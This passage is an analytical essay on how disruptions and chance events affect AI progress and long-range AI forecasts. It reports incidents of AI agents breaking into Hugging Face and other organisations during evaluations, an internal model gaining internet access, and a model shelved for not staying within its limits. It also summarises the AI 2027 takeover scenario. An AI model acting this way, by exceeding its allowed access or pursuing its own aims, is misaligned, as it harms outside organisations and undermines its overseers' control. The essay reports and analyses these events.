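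No rival took a clear lead during this period. In mid-August xAI, Google and DeepSeek all released models, but these scored at least five points below Claude Fable 5, which had led Epoch's index since June. On 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166, compared with the 165.3 predicted for that date by the trend Epoch had fitted to earlier records.

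OpenAI had done much of the work on Astra before the August pause, so the model's score can't show that the pause was harmless. Claude Fable 5 also kept its lead for 12 weeks, well above the median of seven, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The pause may have prolonged that lead by delaying a rival, but Epoch had recorded similarly long leads before anyone paused.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during the resumed training.

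Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. During the 11 days, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. A company can keep selling finished models while it stops work on the next ones.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect. The company had planned an October release but shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, less than two months after that decision, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). OpenAI's customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on the planned October date. If GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6.1 would have been,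 the delay in capability was even shorter.

OpenAI's rivals released new flagship models first. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November. They may not have been responding to OpenAI's difficulties. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, which suggests that it began preparing the model before that summer's pauses.

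Who led at the end of November depended on the test:

- PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis index.
- Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores in which Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 at automating business tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%.
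- Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and law, but found it weak at software engineering.
- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places those two models at the top of Epoch's index.

So OpenAI was still among the leaders seven weeks after training restarted. The pauses and the shelved model delayed OpenAI somewhat and may have let Anthropic and Google win customers that autumn, but they do not seem to have affected the general level of AI capability.

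### Did the Hugging Face breach change policy?

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended the attack, and did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Within weeks, the breach led to the August pause in training and a broad review of what OpenAI's agents had been doing. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Three weeks after training restarted, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

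In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes its main terms. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

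Of the government actions, the Senate inquiry was most clearly a result of the breach. According to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley opened it specifically to examine the incident.

Other government action had started earlier, and counting it as a result of the breach would exaggerate the breach's influence. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies by the autumn. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. New York had finished its law on frontier models by April, though it takes effect only in January 2027.

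OpenAI had another reason to tighten its safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, placed Astra in the highest category of cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules. A model in that category needs stronger safeguards whether or not an earlier model has attacked anybody. Some of the measures would probably have come that autumn anyway, perhaps with less public attention.

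A similar incident might also have caused the same debate a little later. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty evaluations going back to April. OpenAI's agents were therefore not the only ones capable of such an attack, and if Hugging Face had not been attacked, another victim might have come forward within months. However, Hugging Face's disclosure two weeks earlier may have made Anthropic more willing to speak.

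On the available evidence, the breach affected policy more than capability. It probably brought forward promises and inquiries that growing cyber capabilities would have prompted eventually, and it set OpenAI back several weeks. Whether it has a lasting effect depends on what becomes law, because the pauses ended and companies can withdraw from a voluntary accord.

### How large a disruption would be visible

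Epoch's index is too imprecise to detect most of these events. The record score rises by about 14 points a year, so a complete halt at every laboratory for 11 days would lower a later score by 0.4 points. For 19 November 2026, Epoch's trend predicted a record of 168.3, with a 90% range from 164.7 to 174.4. A disruption would have to delay the whole field by about three months to push a new record below that range.

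Effects can also take months to appear. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before it released the model, so training it lost in September 2026 may affect models that come out in 2027. By then other factors, such as new chips or changes in investment, will also have had effects, and the effect of the pause will be hard to isolate.

None of the disruptions affected every leading developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only part of their work in August, while Google and the Chinese companies kept releasing models. During OpenAI's board crisis, its rivals were unharmed and could have hired anyone who left. These cases show how AI development proceeds when some companies are disrupted and others are ready to continue.

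A disruption to the chip supply would be a harder test. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. If an earthquake or a blockade closed its factories for a year, every leading laboratory would run short at about the same time, and none could simply take over another's work.

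## What chance events do to long-range AI forecasts

A forecast for 2035 has to allow for earthquakes, election results and resignations that nobody can foresee. So even a forecaster who perfectly understood the main causes of AI progress would get the date of a future milestone somewhat wrong. The size of the error depends on whether the effects of separate chance events cancel, add up or multiply.

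### Four patterns of error

If AI's history is chaotic, the error in a forecast multiplies by the same factor each year, so the forecast is useful up to some date and almost worthless after it. If it is instead a series of unrelated accidents, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of time. A forecaster who has the growth rate wrong repeats the same mistake every year, so the error grows in proportion to time. Lock-in commits AI development to one of a few separate paths, so a forecast is either about right or wrong by the full distance between two paths.

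Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster expects a milestone in nine years, and that each year chance events move the date forward or back with a standard deviation of four months. If the events are independent, the squares of these deviations add up, so the standard deviation over nine years is √(9 × 4²), or 12 months. Now suppose there are no chance events, but the forecaster has misjudged the growth rate by 30%. The milestone arrives after 9/1.3 years, or 6.9, if progress is 30% faster than expected, and after 9/0.7 years, or 12.9, if it is 30% slower.

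The table extends the illustration to all four patterns and to nearer milestones.

| Pattern | Invented assumption | Error if expected in 1 year | In 4 years | In 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | An error of one week doubles every year | 2 weeks | 16 weeks | 9.8 years |
| Independent shocks | Standard deviation of 4 months a year | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Wrong growth rate | Progress is 30% slower than forecast | 5 months | 21 months | 46 months |
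| Lock-in | A decision in year 3 delays AI by 5 years or not at all | None | 0 or 5 years | 0 or 5 years |

Better knowledge could entirely remove the error from a misjudged growth rate. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, it only extends the forecast horizon by a fixed period. It can't remove the error from independent shocks if the forecaster knows only their general causes, and before a lock-in the forecaster can at best give the right odds for each branch. Contingency therefore limits how accurate forecasts can become, but the error it makes unavoidable may be far smaller than the errors forecasters make now. If a typical error of 46 months from the growth rate combines with an unrelated error of 12 months from shocks, the total is about 48 months. Foreseeing every shock would reduce the total only to 46 months.

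The growth rate could also depend on decisions nobody has made yet, such as whether investors keep paying for larger training runs, so forecasters may be unsure of the rate partly because those decisions are still open.

### How well trends predicted past technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond measured how forecast errors grew for real technologies. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they pretended to be at a past date, estimated its rate of improvement from the six years of data up to then, and predicted its later costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

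In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the fixed amount from the last *m* yearly changes and extends the line for *τ* years. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error, relative to the variance of the shocks, is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The term *τ* comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the rate. The factor in front corrects for estimating the size of the shocks from little data.

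With five yearly changes of data, later shocks and a misjudged rate contribute equally to the squared error after five years. After 20 years, the shock term *τ* is 20 and the rate term *τ*²/*m* is 80, so the misjudged rate accounts for 80% of the squared error. With 33 yearly changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, *τ*²/*m* is only 12 after 20 years, and shocks account for most of the error. More data reduces the error from a misjudged rate but not from later shocks.

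The actual errors grew over time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to carry over from one year into the next, so they cancelled less than independent shocks would. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a single number fitted to the errors, the model agreed well with the results across the 20 years. Some technologies had trend breaks, but these were not large or frequent enough to make the forecasts useless. In forecasts for more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

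Dividing the typical yearly shock by the yearly rate of improvement converts their figures into time. This gives just under six months of progress for transistors, about ten months for computer memory, and 18 months for solar panels. The four months in the illustration are therefore fairly optimistic by the standards of other technologies. However, these shocks include measurement error and changes in demand and raw-material prices, as well as the kind of event historians would call a turning point.

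The results probably make trends look somewhat more reliable than they were. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole period, and nobody could have known at the start which ones those would be. They left out nuclear power, for example, because it had become more expensive. They also forecast costs, which are easier to extrapolate than an AI model's ability to do new kinds of work.

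### The record of human forecasters

People's judgements about the distant future are harder to score than cost trends. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and the information needed to check a precise forecast could be hard to find. He also found very few studies that could show why some forecasts were more accurate than others.

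Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. How quickly accuracy declined also varied. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues say their results undercut the usual claim that accuracy falls the further ahead people look.

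The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, which limits what their results imply for AI. Most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons in any given decade, so a forecaster who predicts no change will usually be right. The list of countries able to make the most advanced chips changes about as slowly, and specialists might forecast it well. But AI capability has changed considerably within single years, so predicting no change would have worked poorly.

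A 2020 forecast of AI shows how much error a wrong growth rate can cause. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing training compute with the computation done by biological brains. The writer Scott Alexander later reviewed the forecast, and a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes his conclusion that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy, but assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Methods take 8.8 years to become ten times as efficient at 30% a year, but only 2.1 years at 200%.

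Cotra's error came more from limited data than from an unforeseeable accident. She took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper on the compute needed to match AlexNet, and later research on other tasks found a higher rate. Nobody in 2020 had much better data, so a forecaster could reasonably have used a wide range of rates but could hardly have known the right one.

### Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge

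The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of this uncertainty cannot be removed. In a preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published in 1957, he assumed that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history. He argued that no scientific method can predict what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

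The transformer illustrates Popper's point. A forecaster who described self-attention in 2012 in enough detail to be useful would have invented it five years early. Popper's argument doesn't depend on chaos or luck, since it would apply even if every discovery had sufficient causes.

But a forecaster can often predict how well a technology will perform without knowing how engineers will achieve it. Farmer and Lafond predicted the costs of dozens of technologies without any information about the inventions behind them. Someone in 2014 could have extended the trend in training compute without knowing that transformers would use most of it. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, so his argument doesn't rule out such forecasts.

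This reply works best when many possible discoveries could each keep a trend going. The trend is a poor guide if progress depends on one uncertain discovery. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that much of the recent gain in efficiency came from only two changes. The reply also fails when nobody knows what level of performance a milestone requires. A forecaster may correctly predict an AI model's benchmark score for 2030 and still not know whether a model with that score could replace a programmer.

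### Two current forecasts, 20 years apart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

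In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simple method that shows which assumptions matter most. It starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

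If the present uplift were only 1.2, the date would be about a year later. If instead the doubling time were ten months, the date would be 21 months later, in early 2030. A fivefold error about the present would therefore matter less than a twofold error about the growth rate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

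The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% of cases in which the panel never agrees. If the two answers came from one person, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

The panel's milestone is also much more demanding. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An automated coder needs to replace people in only one occupation, where a computer can often check the work.

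Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's question doesn't assume this, so forecasters answering it have to allow for bans, wars and recessions.

### Forecasts that moved faster than events

The gap between these groups has grown since the spring. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such a company could presumably replace its programmers too. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is much closer to the panel's AGI, would arrive before 2028.

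Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

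In August, before that surprise, the group had been encouraged because three methods, based on task length, coding uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates for an automated coder. But all three methods extended recent trends in the same industry, so their agreement did little to rule out a shared error. The forecasters also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

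METR's findings also may not support so large a change. The Indian Express gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the increase in speed, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move such dates a lot.

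In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Using the companies' own data, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends imply lengths 41 and 33 times as long. If that gap stayed constant, it would mean only a moderate delay, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration.

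The panel may have erred in the other direction. In its spring survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This suggests the experts underestimated short-term progress, though it doesn't show how far away AGI is by their demanding definition. 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups' forecasts of AGI in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found none especially reliable.

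### Whether single events could explain the gap

The AI Futures Project's April medians for an automated coder are about 20 and 22 years earlier than the panel's median for AGI. The absence of any one of AI's past turning points doesn't seem enough to cause a delay that long. The longest plausible delays for the transformer, AlexNet, the founding of OpenAI, GPT-3 and ChatGPT add up to only about 13 years, even though that total counts some of the same time twice.

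Many small accidents couldn't explain the gap either. If chance events independently moved the date four months earlier or later each year, the typical error after 22 years would be 19 months. The forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI is progressing, how much of that progress will carry over to ordinary work, and how far it has to go. In April, Kokotajlo expected his milestone in a little over two years, while the panel's median was 24 years away. If the milestones were the same, the panel's forecast would imply progress about 11 times slower than Kokotajlo's.

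A large political decision might explain more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a worldwide ban that lasts for the rest of the century. The overall chance then reaches 50% only when the chance without a ban reaches 0.5/0.9, or 56%. If this person's other uncertainty is as wide as the panel's, that delays the median by about three years. A 25% chance of a ban would delay it by about ten. A ban therefore has to be quite likely to account for even half of the gap, and we can't tell from the panel's answers how likely its members thought it was.

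Chance could matter more if AI is already speeding up its own development. A laboratory that gets a better model early can use it to make further progress sooner, so its lead may grow. An event that shifts progress by a month today could then shift it by much more later, which would resemble sensitive dependence. But faster research might also let rivals catch up sooner, which would shrink the lead. METR's study of one company can't show which effect is stronger.

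### A forecast with one decisive vote

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025, the outcome depends on a single decision. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has an AI that takes over most of its research during 2027. When employees find evidence that the AI has aims of its own, a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee continues, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee chooses to slow down, and the company builds safer systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, even when the AI does what people want, power by default ends up with at most a few dozen technology executives and government officials.

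The two endings share the same history until the vote, so in the scenario AI's arrival depends on trends and what happens next depends on a choice. Averaging the endings would be useless, because neither branch leads to a world halfway between them. A forecaster could give each ending a probability, but would also need to say what might change the vote.

A committee's vote to slow down is decisive only if no rival is close behind or the rivals slow down too. With rivals as close as they were in 2026, one company's vote might delay dangerous AI by only a few months. The scenario shows how a single decision could matter, but its branch point is fictional, so it isn't evidence that history will branch there.

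A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true in full. If it contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 11% of the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted this trade-off, saying that specific hypotheses can be valuable even when each is unlikely. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, around the 80th percentile, because most of its authors expected events to take longer.

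The scenario has so far been more accurate about the pace of AI progress than about politics. In August 2026 its authors judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed they had described. They had predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind the leading American company's, and they measured the actual gap at about seven months. But the scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen, and it overestimated public attention to AI. This is only one scenario, graded by its own authors, but the pattern is what one would expect if trends are easier to forecast than government decisions.

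### Which questions suit forecasts and which suit scenarios

Numerical forecasts are best suited to the timing of AI capabilities, provided the forecaster defines the milestone and says whether the date assumes no deliberate slowdown. A trend in benchmark scores gives a fairly narrow range of dates over a year or two, but over ten years the range should be several years wide, mostly because the growth rate is uncertain. Forecasters can narrow it by measuring how well benchmark scores predict performance on real work, which is likely to help more than guessing which laboratory will have the next crisis.

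Forecasters can reasonably predict the general features of technical methods several years ahead, such as the use of neural networks and large amounts of compute. The design that replaces the transformer, if one does, is the kind of future knowledge that Popper argued can't be predicted. A company planning a data centre has to choose chips before that design is known, but it can ask whether they would still be useful if attention became less important.

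Forecasters can predict which developer will lead for only a few months ahead at most. They can be more confident that the leader will be one of a small group of rich companies, since few others can afford the largest training runs, but even that might stop being true within ten years if governments take over AI development or cut off the supply of chips.

Forecasters need to switch from single predictions to scenarios sooner for AI regulation than for other parts of AI development. They can predict that New York's law on frontier models will take effect in January 2027, because the state has already passed it. But predicting American or Chinese policy in 2035 would mean predicting elections, accidents and the judgement of leaders who haven't been chosen yet. A government preparing for 2035 could instead write out a few scenarios, such as a binding treaty, a race between states and a voluntary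 system that companies gradually abandon. It could then look for policies that work acceptably in all of them, and decide in advance what evidence would show which scenario it was in.
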